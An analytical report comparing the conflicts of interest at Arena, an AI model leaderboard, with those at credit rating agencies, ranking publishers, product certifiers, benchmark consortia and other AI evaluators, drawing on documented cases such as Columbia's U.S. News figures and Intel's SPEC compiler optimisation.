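The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) divided conflicts of interest into those that an agency must manage and those it must avoid. Being paid by an issuer is in the first group, so regulators have let issuers keep paying for ratings but restricted related practices. Rule 17g-5 contains the main limits on conflicts, and other rules cover records and publication.

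| Requirement for US agencies | Closest equivalent at Arena |
|---|---|
| No rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of the past year's net revenue | None published |
| No role in fee negotiations for people who determine ratings | None in its written policy |
| A yearly list of the 20 largest clients by revenue, for the SEC | None published |
| Public histories of past ratings | Public score history since May 2023 |
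| Yearly examination by the SEC | None; outsiders can recalculate scores from released votes |

The 10% limit would be hard for Arena to meet. A company needs at least 11 customers of similar size to keep each below 10% of its revenue, so Arena would probably have to find much of its income outside the leading laboratories. The client list requirement would be easier to adopt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, rating agencies file their lists with the SEC, so Arena could give its own to an independent reviewer if it didn't want to publish it.

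Rules requiring credit rating agencies to separate their analysts from their business staff have not always worked. In examinations the SEC reported in 2013, four smaller agencies had failed to separate the two, according to Carrier Management (2013). One large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods. In 2014 the SEC added a rule on conflicts arising from sales and marketing.

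In December 2009, the SEC extended Rule 17g-5 to make issuers of structured products share more information, so that agencies they had not hired could rate the same products. Agencies, issuers and underwriters must disclose potential conflicts and more about the rating process, according to DFIN's *What is SEC Rule 17g-5?* (2023). Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that the US rules of 2006 to 2010 failed and that one of them made rating shopping worse. An SEC official has since hinted that the regulator might reassess Rule 17g-5, according to GlobalCapital.

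Some evidence suggests that regulation helped. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that regulatory pressure made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win market share. Investor-paid agencies had tended to change their ratings before issuer-paid ones did, and *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) found that this lead shrank after the US reforms of 2002 to 2006. Neither result shows which rule was responsible, and public anger or lawsuits may also have made agencies more careful.

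The European Union went further on ownership, and since 2013 has barred an agency from rating a company if a shareholder with 10% or more of the agency also owns 10% or more of that company. It also generally stops an investor from holding 5% or more of each of two agencies. The first limit would have missed much of what Kedia and colleagues measured. Davis, with 6.9% of Moody's, would have been exempt, and Berkshire would have been covered only for companies in which it owned at least 10%.

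The SEC still regulates US credit rating agencies, 11 of which are registered according to a 2026 SEC notice. In April 2026 its staff published a report on 2025, listed in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. In August 2026 the SEC declined to let Egan-Jones add asset-backed and government securities to its registration, though Egan-Jones (2026) says it expects to resolve the SEC's concerns.

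### How far the comparison with Arena goes

Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public corporate bond issue in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay. This made it hard for issuers to hide a bad grade, but Moody's still favoured companies that its large shareholders owned. Arena's best defence is that it similarly doesn't require payment for a place in its ranking, but the bond ratings show that such a policy protects better against rating shopping than against favouritism.

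Researchers measured small biases in corporate bond ratings, a fifth of a category in one study and about half a step in another. An error of that size rarely changes whether an investor gets repaid, but even a small bias could change which model ranks first on Arena.

A rating agency could, however, raise the share of one collateralized debt obligation (CDO) that it rated AAA without affecting any other CDO, whereas a change to one of Arena's filters affects many models at once. Arena's staff can favour one provider more precisely through private tests and rubrics, by granting a test to that provider alone or rewording a criterion that matters mainly to one model.

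Researchers could apply Griffin and Tang's method to Arena if they had the raw votes and a customer list. They would add each filter and correction in turn and check whether customers' models gained more than others of similar strength. Jiang and colleagues' method would be harder to copy, because it relied on a second agency that rated the same bonds and had not changed how it charged. No other ranking uses the same voters and prompts as Arena, so a gap between two rankings could reflect different users' tastes.

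The study of Moody's shareholders is a closer match, since Arena's investors also own parts of companies it ranks. But Kedia and colleagues could find the bias only because large investors in listed companies must report their holdings. Arena and most of the AI laboratories its investors partly own are private, so outsiders could check for a similar bias only if Arena published every stake above, say, 5% and those shareholders' investments in ranked companies.

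## The record of ranking publishers

QS, a British company, ranks universities around the world and sells them advertising, advice and data. Russian law requires universities to publish their large purchasing contracts, including any with companies that rank them. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used these records to test whether QS's ranking had favoured its customers. Outsiders cannot yet run a similar test on Arena.

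### Universities that paid QS

Chirikov examined the 28 Russian universities in QS's main ranking for 2021. Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, reported that 22 of them had spent $2,857,880 on QS-related services over eight years. Some of that money went to travel rather than to QS, so Chirikov counted contracts instead of dollars. About a quarter of the universities had signed at least five contracts, and he called these frequent clients.

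Between the 2016 and 2021 rankings, frequent clients rose by 191 places on average and the other universities by 74. Universities that were improving anyway might have bought more services, so Chirikov also checked the ranking by Times Higher Education (THE), a company that uses similar measures and had few contracts in Russia. In that ranking, the two groups' progress did not differ significantly. He concluded that frequent contracts had raised universities by about 140 extra places in the QS ranking. With so few universities, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 15 to 265 places.

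The ratio of teachers to students, which made up 20% of the QS score, suggests how this could have happened. Universities calculated the ratio themselves, and QS could accept or reject their figures. Frequent clients' scores on this measure rose by about 14 points more than Chirikov's comparisons predicted, though this result is weaker than the one for overall rank because its 95% interval includes zero. Neither THE's figures nor those the universities gave the Russian government showed a similar improvement. Chirikov suspects that QS's staff accepted flattering figures more readily from good customers, without meaning to favour them.

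But a university determined to rise might buy advice and also work harder on its ranking. Chirikov answers that such a university would have reported inflated figures to THE as well. That is a good reply if the university wanted to rise in rankings generally, but not if it was aiming at QS. It could have learned from QS's consultants how QS counts a full-time teacher, or put more effort into nominating academics for QS's reputation survey, which made up 40% of the score. Either would raise its rank at QS and not at THE, even if QS treated every university alike. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because universities signed most of the contracts in the same years they rose, and some may have bought advertising because they had good news to advertise.

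QS denied that its contracts influenced its rankings. The PIE News' *Study finds link between uni rankings and QS contracts* (2021) quotes QS's chief marketing officer, who described the rankings team as "functionally independent" and subject to conflict-of-interest policies. QS also told Inside Higher Ed that its consulting contracts say the advice has "no direct relation to inclusion or improvement in any international rankings". Such a clause may stop a client from demanding a better place, but it doesn't stop an employee from trusting a familiar client's figures too easily. QS could have answered better by publishing how often it rejected clients' data and how often it rejected other universities' data.

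A better test became possible when QS suspended all commercial activity in Russia at the start of the war in Ukraine but went on ranking Russian universities, as Inside Higher Ed later reported. If the contracts had raised the frequent clients' rankings, those universities should have fallen relative to other Russian universities once the contracts stopped. Favouritism would probably fade faster than the benefit of advice, since the universities would still know how to fill in QS's forms.

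Arena's text ranking doesn't use figures supplied by providers, so its staff can't accept a flattering one without checking it, as the publisher of a university ranking could with a staff-to-student ratio. Paid advice is a closer parallel, since a laboratory can use Arena's feedback to please Arena's voters in particular. But the laboratory has to change its model's answers to do this, which may make them more useful, while a university can recount its teachers without improving anything for its students.

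### Magazines that review their advertisers

Selling advertising to the companies one reviews is a much older conflict of interest, and researchers have had better data on it. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) studied which mutual funds five American publications recommended or featured between 1997 and 2002. They compared funds of the same type in the same month, adjusting for past returns, fees, size, star ratings from the research firm Morningstar, and each fund company's total advertising. They could therefore test whether a company that advertised in *Money*, one of the five publications, got more favorable coverage there than a similar company that spent as much on advertising elsewhere.

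| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from fund companies | Usual chance of a positive mention for a fund | Increase from $1 million of advertising there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 points |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| *Money* | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | | None found |
| *New York Times* | 1.1% | | None found |

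A million dollars of advertising in *SmartMoney* roughly doubled the chance that it would recommend one of the advertiser's funds. All three magazines favoured their advertisers, but neither newspaper did. Fund companies spent more in the *Journal* than in any of the magazines, but they supplied only a small share of either newspaper's advertising revenue. The *Journal* column in the study also mostly reported news and seldom made recommendations.

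The researchers could not assign advertising at random, so they tried to rule out other explanations. The magazines published more praise of advertisers' funds but not more criticism. If advertising had merely made readers curious about a company, both should have increased. Companies that began advertising in *Money* in the six months before it published its annual list of 100 recommended funds were also more likely to appear on the list than companies that didn't.

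Readers lost little from the bias. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that advertisers' funds displaced eight or nine others from *Money*'s list of 100, and that the displaced funds would have performed about as well. The fund companies gained much more, because a positive mention in one of the magazines was associated with an inflow of 7% to 8% of a fund's assets over the next year. An editor choosing among many similar funds can favour an advertiser without giving readers noticeably bad advice.

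Wine critics seem to have resisted advertisers' influence better. Reuter (2009), in *Does Advertising Bias Product Reviews?*, compared *Wine Spectator*, which sells advertising to wineries, with *Wine Advocate*, which does not. According to the Wine Economist's *Do Advertised Wines Get Higher Ratings?* (2009), *Wine Spectator* gave its advertisers' wines an average of 87.50 points and other wines 87.58, while *Wine Advocate* gave the same two groups 88.15 and 88.65. Relative to *Wine Advocate*, *Wine Spectator* therefore favoured its advertisers by about 0.4 points. Reuter's fuller analysis puts the gap at just under one point.

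Reuter found only weak evidence that *Wine Spectator* caused the gap by tasting advertisers' wines a second time. Retastings could explain at most half of it, and only among American wines that both magazines had rated. The rest may exist because the wineries that advertise in *Wine Spectator* make the kind of wine its critics like. The magazine was no more likely to give its awards to advertisers than to other wineries. Reuter concluded that advertising may have a slight influence but that the magazine largely protects its reviewers from it.

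*New study suggests that Wine Spectator advertisers get higher ratings* (2009), a Blind Taste post whose author wrote a competing wine guide, argues that this conclusion is too lenient, because even a half-point gain from selective retasting would mean that advertising influences ratings. The author also suspects that advertising helps wineries get reviewed, but offers only anecdotes. Reuter's comparison of scores could not have detected that effect, because unreviewed wines have no scores.

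The two studies' results probably differ because the publications' staff had different decisions to make. *Wine Spectator* says its critics taste without knowing the producer, which would make it hard for them to favour an advertiser. Magazine editors recommending funds knew which company ran each one, and they had to choose from far more acceptable funds than they had space to mention.

Arena's voters are like the wine critics, and its staff are more like the editors when they decide which models to show more often or retire. Testing several variants of a model privately resembles retasting selected wines.

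### Columbia's figures

The American company U.S. News & World Report, once a news magazine and now known mostly for its rankings, placed Columbia University in a tie for second in its 2022 ranking of universities, up from 18th in 1988. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wondered why it had risen so far. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022) checked the figures that the university had supplied and found discrepancies, always in Columbia's favour.

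| Measure | Columbia's figure for U.S. News | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's figure after its review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time teachers with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Teachers who work full time | 96.5% | 74.1% | |
| Students per teacher | 6 | 8 to 11 | |

Thaddeus had no inside information. For class sizes, he copied enrolments from Columbia's online course directory, using the Internet Archive for courses that Columbia had taken down. The directory did not show which of 939 graduate-level classes included undergraduates, so he got his range by calculating the result first as if none did and then as if all did. For part-time teachers, he only had to check a federal database. Columbia had told U.S. News that it had 173 of them outside its medical school, but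 had told the government 1,662.

In September 2022 Columbia admitted errors in its figures on class sizes and degrees, blaming "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". The corrected figures in the table come from Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022). Those for class sizes are from a later year than the ones Thaddeus checked. Columbia fell 16 places to 18th that month, but it had sent U.S. News no data for the new ranking, so the fall does not measure how much the old figures had helped.

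Students sued, saying the false figures had led them to enrol and overpay. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Stempel of Reuters. After legal fees, about $6 million would remain for some 22,000 students, or roughly $270 each.

No one has shown that Columbia paid U.S. News for leniency, and carelessness is enough to explain the case. The publisher relied on universities to count their own classes and teachers. It evidently failed to notice that Columbia, one of its leading universities, had reported nearly ten times as many part-time teachers to the government as it had to U.S. News. Arena had a similar problem when Meta submitted a customised Llama 4 instead of the version it released. Outsiders found both discrepancies because they could compare Columbia's figures with a federal database and Meta's submission with the downloadable model.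 They can't make that comparison when a model stays private.

### The law schools' boycott

Ranked institutions can also pressure a publisher by refusing to cooperate. Yale Law School withdrew from the U.S. News law school ranking on 16 November 2022, and Harvard's law school announced its own withdrawal the same day (Hurtado and Maglione 2022, *‘Profoundly flawed’*). Yale had ranked first every year. Its dean, Heather Gerken, complained that some of the school's best initiatives "perversely work to lower our scores" and called the publisher "a for-profit magazine" (Gerken 2022, *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*). By February 2023, 42 law schools had joined the boycott, according to TaxProf Blog's *ABA Journal, US News Changes Its Rankings System Amid Boycotts*.

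U.S. News conceded much of this in less than seven weeks. On 2 January 2023 it wrote to law deans that it would rely less on surveys of schools' reputations, which had made up 40% of the score, and more on whether graduates passed the bar exam and found work. It dropped spending per student and student debt, which had counted for 10% and 5%, according to the old weights TaxProf Blog printed beside the letter. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* adds that graduates in further study would now count fully as employed, as would those on long-term fellowships funded by their own school if the job required or favoured a law degree.

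Most of these changes are easy to defend. How much a school spends is a poor guide to how well it teaches, and students care about jobs. The fellowship rule is harder to defend, because a rich school can improve its employment figures by paying its own graduates. But U.S. News made the changes after the schools it ranked had organised against it, and it had told the deans that it largely agreed with their complaints. A few large laboratories could put similar pressure on Arena by jointly withholding early access to their models.

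The publisher made some concessions, and it offered more detailed profiles to schools that returned its questionnaire. But it kept ranking the schools that refused, which it could do because much of the information about law schools is public. Arena can likewise rank any released model whose maker sells access to everyone, but it can't run a private test for a laboratory that doesn't take part.

U.S. News also changed its undergraduate ranking in September 2023. *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology* (Kelchen, 2023) describes a move away from figures that colleges compile themselves, after the Columbia scandal. New measures from a federal database included the share of graduates earning more than $32,000 a year and the graduation rate of students whose parents had not been to college. These figures would be harder for a college to distort, but they cover fewer people.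 The graduation rate counts only students who received federal financial aid.

### Selling badges to the winners

U.S. News earns money from many of the institutions it ranks. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's office, which has investigated the company's hospital rankings, hospitals pay U.S. News to display a "best hospitals" badge, subscribe to the detailed data, advertise, and appear as a "Featured Hospital". One hospital in Kansas acknowledged paying $42,000 to use the badge for a year.

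Selling badges creates a worse incentive than Arena's paid evaluations, because only hospitals that have done well will buy them. The publisher's fee depends on the result, as a rating agency's does when a bond issuer pays only for a rating it chooses to publish. A publisher can also sell more badges by adding categories, each with its own winners. As far as anyone knows, Arena charges for testing whatever the outcome. It would have the same problem as the badge sellers if it charged laboratories to advertise a first place, which they now do for free.

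The City Attorney argues that federal rules require U.S. News to disclose these payments alongside its endorsements. He demanded records, and U.S. News asked a court to block the demand. A judge refused, according to Courthouse News' *US News World Report fails to block San Francisco subpoenas*, and the company said it would appeal. The ruling concerned only whether the city could seek the information, and no court has found that a hospital's payments improved its rank.

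### Gartner in court

Gartner, an American research company, resembles Arena more closely than publishers of university rankings do. Its "Magic Quadrant" charts sort technology companies into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players, and corporate buyers use them to decide what to purchase. Gartner sells research and advice both to those buyers and to the companies on the charts. It publishes principles on its independence and has an ombuds office that hears complaints.

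Two technology companies sued Gartner over their places in its rankings. ZL Technologies sued in California in 2009, and NetScout sued in Connecticut in 2014, alleging that Gartner rewarded companies that bought its services. Both lost because the courts treated the placements as opinions, which American law protects even when they damage a business. Connecticut's supreme court upheld the ruling against NetScout in 2020.

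The judges who ruled for Gartner treated its placements as opinions, so they didn't need to find out whether money had affected them. No trial tested the critics' main accusation, so the rulings don't establish that Gartner's rankings were free of bias. Arena would probably have a similar defence for a ranking based on its own rubrics, such as the Alignment Index. Its defence might be weaker if it misreported votes, since a vote count is a fact that a court could check.

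### What it costs to take no money from the ranked

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit publisher, avoids most of these conflicts. It buys the products it tests from ordinary shops and takes no advertising, relying mainly on members' fees and donations. Manufacturers therefore can't send it specially prepared samples or threaten to cancel advertisements.

There was no sign that refusing advertising helped Consumer Reports pick better mutual funds than the magazines did. Reuter and Zitzewitz included its recommendations in their study as a comparison. The American share funds it picked earned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds, or about 1.6 points a year, though the shortfall was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for risk. Before adjusting for risk, the best-performing recommendations came from the *New York Times*, which took fund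 companies' advertising.

The subscription model is also expensive for readers. To replace its annualised $100 million from paid evaluations with subscriptions at $50 a year, Arena would need two million subscribers. Few people would pay that for a table of scores, and charging visitors would drive away many of the voters who produce it. A smaller publisher with no investors could operate on much less, though it would still have to pay for every answer from the models it ranked.

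Buying at retail also means waiting until a product is on sale. The Blind Taste writer wanted wine critics to refuse all advertising from wineries, but he still accepted free samples for his own guide because he saw no other way to review wines before they reached the shops. A company that ranked AI models and bought access like any other customer would have tested the version of Llama 4 that Meta actually released. But it would have had no score to publish on launch day, when companies and reporters most want one, and no unreleased models to attract voters.

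## The record of standards and certification bodies

Consumer Reports stays independent of manufacturers by taking no money from them. Most product certifiers depend on fees from the manufacturers whose electrical plugs, medical devices and other products they test, so they have had to find other ways to earn trust.

One way to limit conflicts of interest is to divide the work. A standards body writes the test, a certifier applies it to products for a fee, and an accreditor inspects the certifier. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but doesn't certify products. The German company TÜV Rheinland certifies products, and accreditors such as A2LA in the United States assess certifiers. A manufacturer that pays a certifier therefore can't easily get the test rewritten, and a certifier that passes everything risks losing its accreditation.

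Arena writes its own test and uses it to rank models from companies that buy its services. No accreditor oversees Arena, and none needs to, because a ranking has no pass mark and so isn't a certification in the formal sense. But the rules for certifiers cover the same conflict of interest in much more detail than Arena's own rules do.

### What a certifier must do to stay impartial

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), usually known as ISO/IEC 17065, is the main international standard for product certifiers. It lets clients pay for certification but requires the certifier to manage the risks this creates.

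The certifier must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its owners, finances, contracts and sales commissions. It must also show how it removes or reduces each one. The people who test a product may not also decide whether it passes. Arena has not published a similar analysis, which would have to cover its investors' stakes in laboratories and the share of its revenue that comes from its largest customer.

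A certifier may not act as a consultant to its clients. European Accreditation, an association of accreditors, says this means the certifier may not help design, make, install, maintain or distribute a product it assesses. The certifier may sell other services if it first evaluates the risk to its impartiality.

Some of Arena's business would be hard to fit into these rules. Telling a laboratory that its model loses on legal questions is probably just reporting a test result. Supplying conversations for the laboratory to train on is closer to helping design the model. Arena's router, Max, sends users' work to particular models, which looks much like distribution.

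The standard also requires outside oversight, usually by a committee. *ISO/IEC 17065* (Abdullah, 2026) says the committee advises on the certifier's impartiality policies. No single interest may dominate the committee, and the certifier's own staff count as one interest. If managers ignore its advice, the committee may act independently, for instance by informing the accreditor.

Arena could set up such a committee without an accreditor and give seats to a large laboratory, a small provider, academic researchers and businesses that use the ranking. Its members could have asked why Arena dropped its 20% limit on sharing data with providers. They would be less useful against a biased decision about one model, because they might never hear of the decision.

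### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

An impartial certifier can still fail if it checks the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone, which was cheaper and more dangerous than medical-grade silicone (Hielard and Taix, 2018). TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met European safety rules. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them before the authorities withdrew them in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

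PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland as its "notified body", the European Union's term for a certifier that a member state has authorised to assess such products. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP's founder later admitted ordering employees to hide the unapproved gel from them.

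PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that PIP's purchases of approved gel did not match its sales. Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of gel, so an inspector who finds invoices for only 10 tonnes of approved gel knows that the factory is also filling implants with something else.

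The courts have struggled to decide how far TÜV Rheinland was to blame:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | French lower court | TÜV Rheinland is liable and must pay millions of euros |
| July 2015 | French appeal court | It is not liable, and hundreds of women must repay their damages |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but must act on signs of a fault |
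| October 2018 | France's Court of Cassation | The 2015 decision had no sound legal basis, and another court must rehear the case |

The EU court left liability to national courts (Taylor Wessing, 2017). In its 2018 ruling, the Court of Cassation relied on the purchase records. A TÜV Rheinland subcontractor had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials, so in the court's view the certifiers should have investigated further.

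French criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). The company could still have been negligent, since a careless inspector is easier to deceive. It acknowledged in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that French appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021. In May 2023, 13 years after the implants were withdrawn, the Court of Cassation was still ruling on appeals from both sides.

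Nobody has shown that PIP's fees made TÜV Rheinland lenient. But manufacturers choose their certifiers, so a certifier that insisted on surprise visits and laboratory tests that the law didn't require might have lost clients to a cheaper rival. According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its rules. Certifiers must now audit these manufacturers without notice at least once every five years.

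Arena has a similar weakness when it publishes a score before a model's release, because it relies on the provider's written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical. Staff could check this after the release by sending the same few hundred prompts to both versions and comparing the answers. They would have to repeat the check from time to time, since a provider can change a model running on its own computers without telling anyone.

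### Testers whose funders want strict results

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit that crash-tests cars. They pay when people get hurt, so they lose money if the institute gives an unsafe car a good rating. In 2012 the institute introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested this way, only three earned one of the top two grades.

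Carmakers then strengthened the driver's side, but some did much less for the passenger's side. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned the top grade on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top grade. Funding from insurers had not stopped carmakers from designing for the test, but it gave the institute a strong reason to look for this and to add a passenger-side test, which it did in 2017.

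Funding of this kind may not last. Fire insurers, who wanted fewer fires, backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894. It later came to depend on manufacturers' fees, and its commercial arm, UL Solutions, listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024. UL's inspectors still visit factories without notice to check that products match the sample that passed. A certifier paid by manufacturers can therefore make unannounced checks, which TÜV Rheinland did not do at PIP.

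The closest equivalent in AI to a car insurer is a business that must pay when a model misleads its customers. Such businesses would want a tester to find serious faults, and that interest would suit Arena's safety ranking and Alignment Index. They would have little reason to pay for accuracy at the top of the text ranking, where choosing the third-best model instead of the best would cost them almost nothing.

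### Computer makers that test one another

Companies that make computers write many of the standard speed tests themselves, through non-profit consortia. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which four computer makers founded in 1988, tests processors and servers. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) tests database systems. MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, but not the quality of the models' answers.

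The companies that a test measures also choose what goes into it. SPEC (2026) lists AMD, Arm, Intel, NVIDIA and seven other companies as members of the committee behind its new processor test. The committee considered more than 70 programs and built the test from 38 of them. A chip maker on the committee has an interest in choosing programs that run well on its own chips, but its rivals on the committee can object.

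The table compares how the three consortia handle results. The MLPerf column follows MLCommons' rules as of May 2024.

| | SPEC | TPC | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a result | Committee members, usually over two weeks | An auditor, or for simpler tests a board of members; then any member for 60 days | The other companies submitting results, over about three weeks |
| Withdrawal before publication | Allowed, and stays confidential | A company can abandon an audit in confidence | Allowed until a week before publication |
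| Withdrawal after publication | Not the usual remedy for a broken rule | Usually allowed in the first six months, but the result stays listed for 120 days, marked as withdrawn | No specific rule |
| If a published result broke the rules | "NC" (non-compliant) replaces the score, with the reason | TPC withdraws it and says so | A committee appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest |

Under SPEC's published rules (2024), every result gets a main reviewer, who should not work for a company that supplied technology affecting the measured speed. Other committee members may also review the result. If the committee rejects it, the company that submitted it can appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board.

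The auditing system for TPC's main tests resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. According to TPC (2024), the company under test picks an auditor from an approved list, negotiates the fee and pays the auditor directly. But TPC licenses the auditors, can revoke their licences, and tells them to choose the stricter reading when a rule is ambiguous. Rivals also receive a report detailed enough to repeat the test and have 60 days to challenge the result, a check that the pollution auditors in Gujarat did not face.

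A company also can't avoid a challenge at TPC by withdrawing its result, because the review continues. If it withdraws after a challenge, the public list shows that it did.

Companies that submit results to MLPerf do most of the reviewing themselves, without separate auditors. Each company must review at least one other submission, and the companies vote on disputes they can't settle by discussion. A company may vote on its own results. MLCommons says the process works through "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest", since competitors sit on the same committee.

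With 20 submitters, each company has only a twentieth of the votes. But the votes aren't fully independent, because several server makers may submit machines built around the same company's chips, and they all gain if the committee accepts a method that makes those chips look faster. MLCommons gives a company and its subsidiaries one vote between them, but the company's business partners vote separately.

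MLPerf's timetable also allows selective disclosure. Submitters receive a summary of everyone's results half an hour after the deadline and can still withdraw their own 19 days later. A company that sees it has lost to a rival can therefore remove its result before publication. Model providers on Arena have similar freedom with unreleased models.

None of the three consortia counts the tests that a company runs in its own laboratory before submitting one. However, luck affects their scores less than Arena's, because a computer runs the same program at nearly the same speed each time. For an older processor test, SPEC expected repeated runs to agree to within 1.75%, so picking the fastest of many runs would add little to a score.

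### When Intel's compiler recognised the test

The best-documented failure of this kind of review concerns SPEC CPU 2017, the previous version of the processor test. Testers receive it as source code and must translate it into processor instructions with a program called a compiler. A better compiler also speeds up ordinary software, so SPEC lets companies use good ones, but it forbids tuning that helps only the test, which it calls a "benchmark special".

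ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reports that SPEC added a warning to more than 2,000 published results in February 2024. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of one test program and its data to make that program run faster. It said it would publish no more results that relied on this optimization. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the final count above 2,600, mostly for one generation of Intel's server chips.

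The technology site Phoronix estimated that the trick could raise the overall score for integer calculations by 9%. That score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results (the tenth root of their product), so one program alone would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰) to raise it by 9%. A buyer whose software did something else would have seen none of this gain.

SPEC's committee ruled against the affected results even though its members include Intel, as well as Dell and HPE, which had submitted some of them. It publishes its reasons beside each affected score. Arena has never attached a comparable explanation to the scores of models that providers tuned for its voters. It regards tuning for users' preferences as legitimate, and a ban would be hard to enforce because its users keep asking new questions.

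But SPEC acted late. ServeTheHome reported in *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* that Intel had already removed the optimisation from a newer version of its compiler, and suspected that SPEC had known for some time. Buyers had been comparing the inflated scores for a year or more by the time SPEC acted. SPEC also left the numbers visible "for historical reference" instead of replacing them with "NC", so Tom's Hardware's word "invalidates" is a little strong.

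SPEC has kept the ban in its new test, whose SPEC rules devote a section to defining benchmark specials and detecting them.

### What Arena could borrow, and what it does better

Arena could adopt several of these practices without changing how people vote. It could list withdrawn private tests for 120 days after a model's release, as TPC does with withdrawn results. It could let a rival laboratory's engineers examine the filters under a confidentiality agreement before a disputed score loses its preliminary label. SPEC must charge every prospective full member on non-discriminatory terms, whereas outsiders cannot compare the prices Arena's customers pay.

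Review by rivals would do little about rules that suit all the large laboratories, and could make them worse if those laboratories held most of the votes. SPEC lets universities join as associates but gives them no vote in general elections. Its committees may require a majority of more than two-thirds, in which case any four of 11 voting companies could block a change. In 2011 AMD left BAPCo, another industry consortium, implying that BAPCo's test for office computers was biased towards Intel.

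Committees are also slow. According to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*, SPEC took nine years to replace its main processor test, which gave compiler makers that long to learn the old one. MLPerf moves faster, but its working groups still allow about 28 weeks to plan and build a new test. Arena is less than four years old, and the leading AI models have changed many times in that period. Arena's users supply fresh prompts every day without a committee having to agree on them.

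Companies can also choose not to enter the consortia's tests. MLCommons had more than 125 members and affiliates in 2025, and only members and approved test partners may submit MLPerf results for review, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*. Anyone else who publishes a score must call it unverified. The June 2026 round of training tests covered 95 systems with 13 kinds of AI chip, MLCommons reported, but a company whose chip did badly in its own laboratory didn't have to enter. TPC does let a company publish a result for a rival's product without the rival's permission, after 60 days in which members can object that the tester didn't try hard enough. Arena doesn't need a provider's consent to rank a released model, and its voters have no competing product to sell.

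## How other AI evaluators handle money and access

Other organisations that test AI models also need money, access or both from the companies that build them. Design Arena ranks models by users' votes, as Arena does. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI mostly give models fixed tests. Scale AI publishes rankings, but its main business is selling training data. METR, a non-profit, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government.

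| | Who pays | Who owns it | Who grants access | Laboratories' say over publication | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Arena | Mostly laboratories | Founders and investors | Providers, through their ordinary APIs | None known for the public ranking | Its main investors |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and AI companies | Founders and investors | It buys access; laboratories offer some early | None known for public tests | Its testing methods |
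| Scale AI | Buyers of data, including laboratories | Meta (49%) and others | Providers, through their ordinary APIs | None known | Some of its customers |
| Epoch AI | Donors and clients, including OpenAI | Non-profit | Mostly tests released models | OpenAI delayed news of its funding | OpenAI's role in FrontierMath |
| METR | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Non-profit | Laboratories, for unreleased models | They can remove confidential details | Many donors, remaining conflicts, major redactions |
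| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | British government | Laboratories, for unreleased models | Terms mostly unpublished | Selected results |

### Two companies that sell to laboratories

Design Arena is the closest to Arena in method and income. A visitor describes a website, logo or video, four unnamed models each make one, and the visitor ranks the results by comparing them in pairs. Sacra estimates that Design Arena's annualised revenue reached $60 million in July 2026, mostly from laboratories whose models it ranks. It had about ten employees and had raised $7.9 million from investors. Design Arena has far less investor money to fall back on than Arena, so it would probably find it harder to refuse a large customer.

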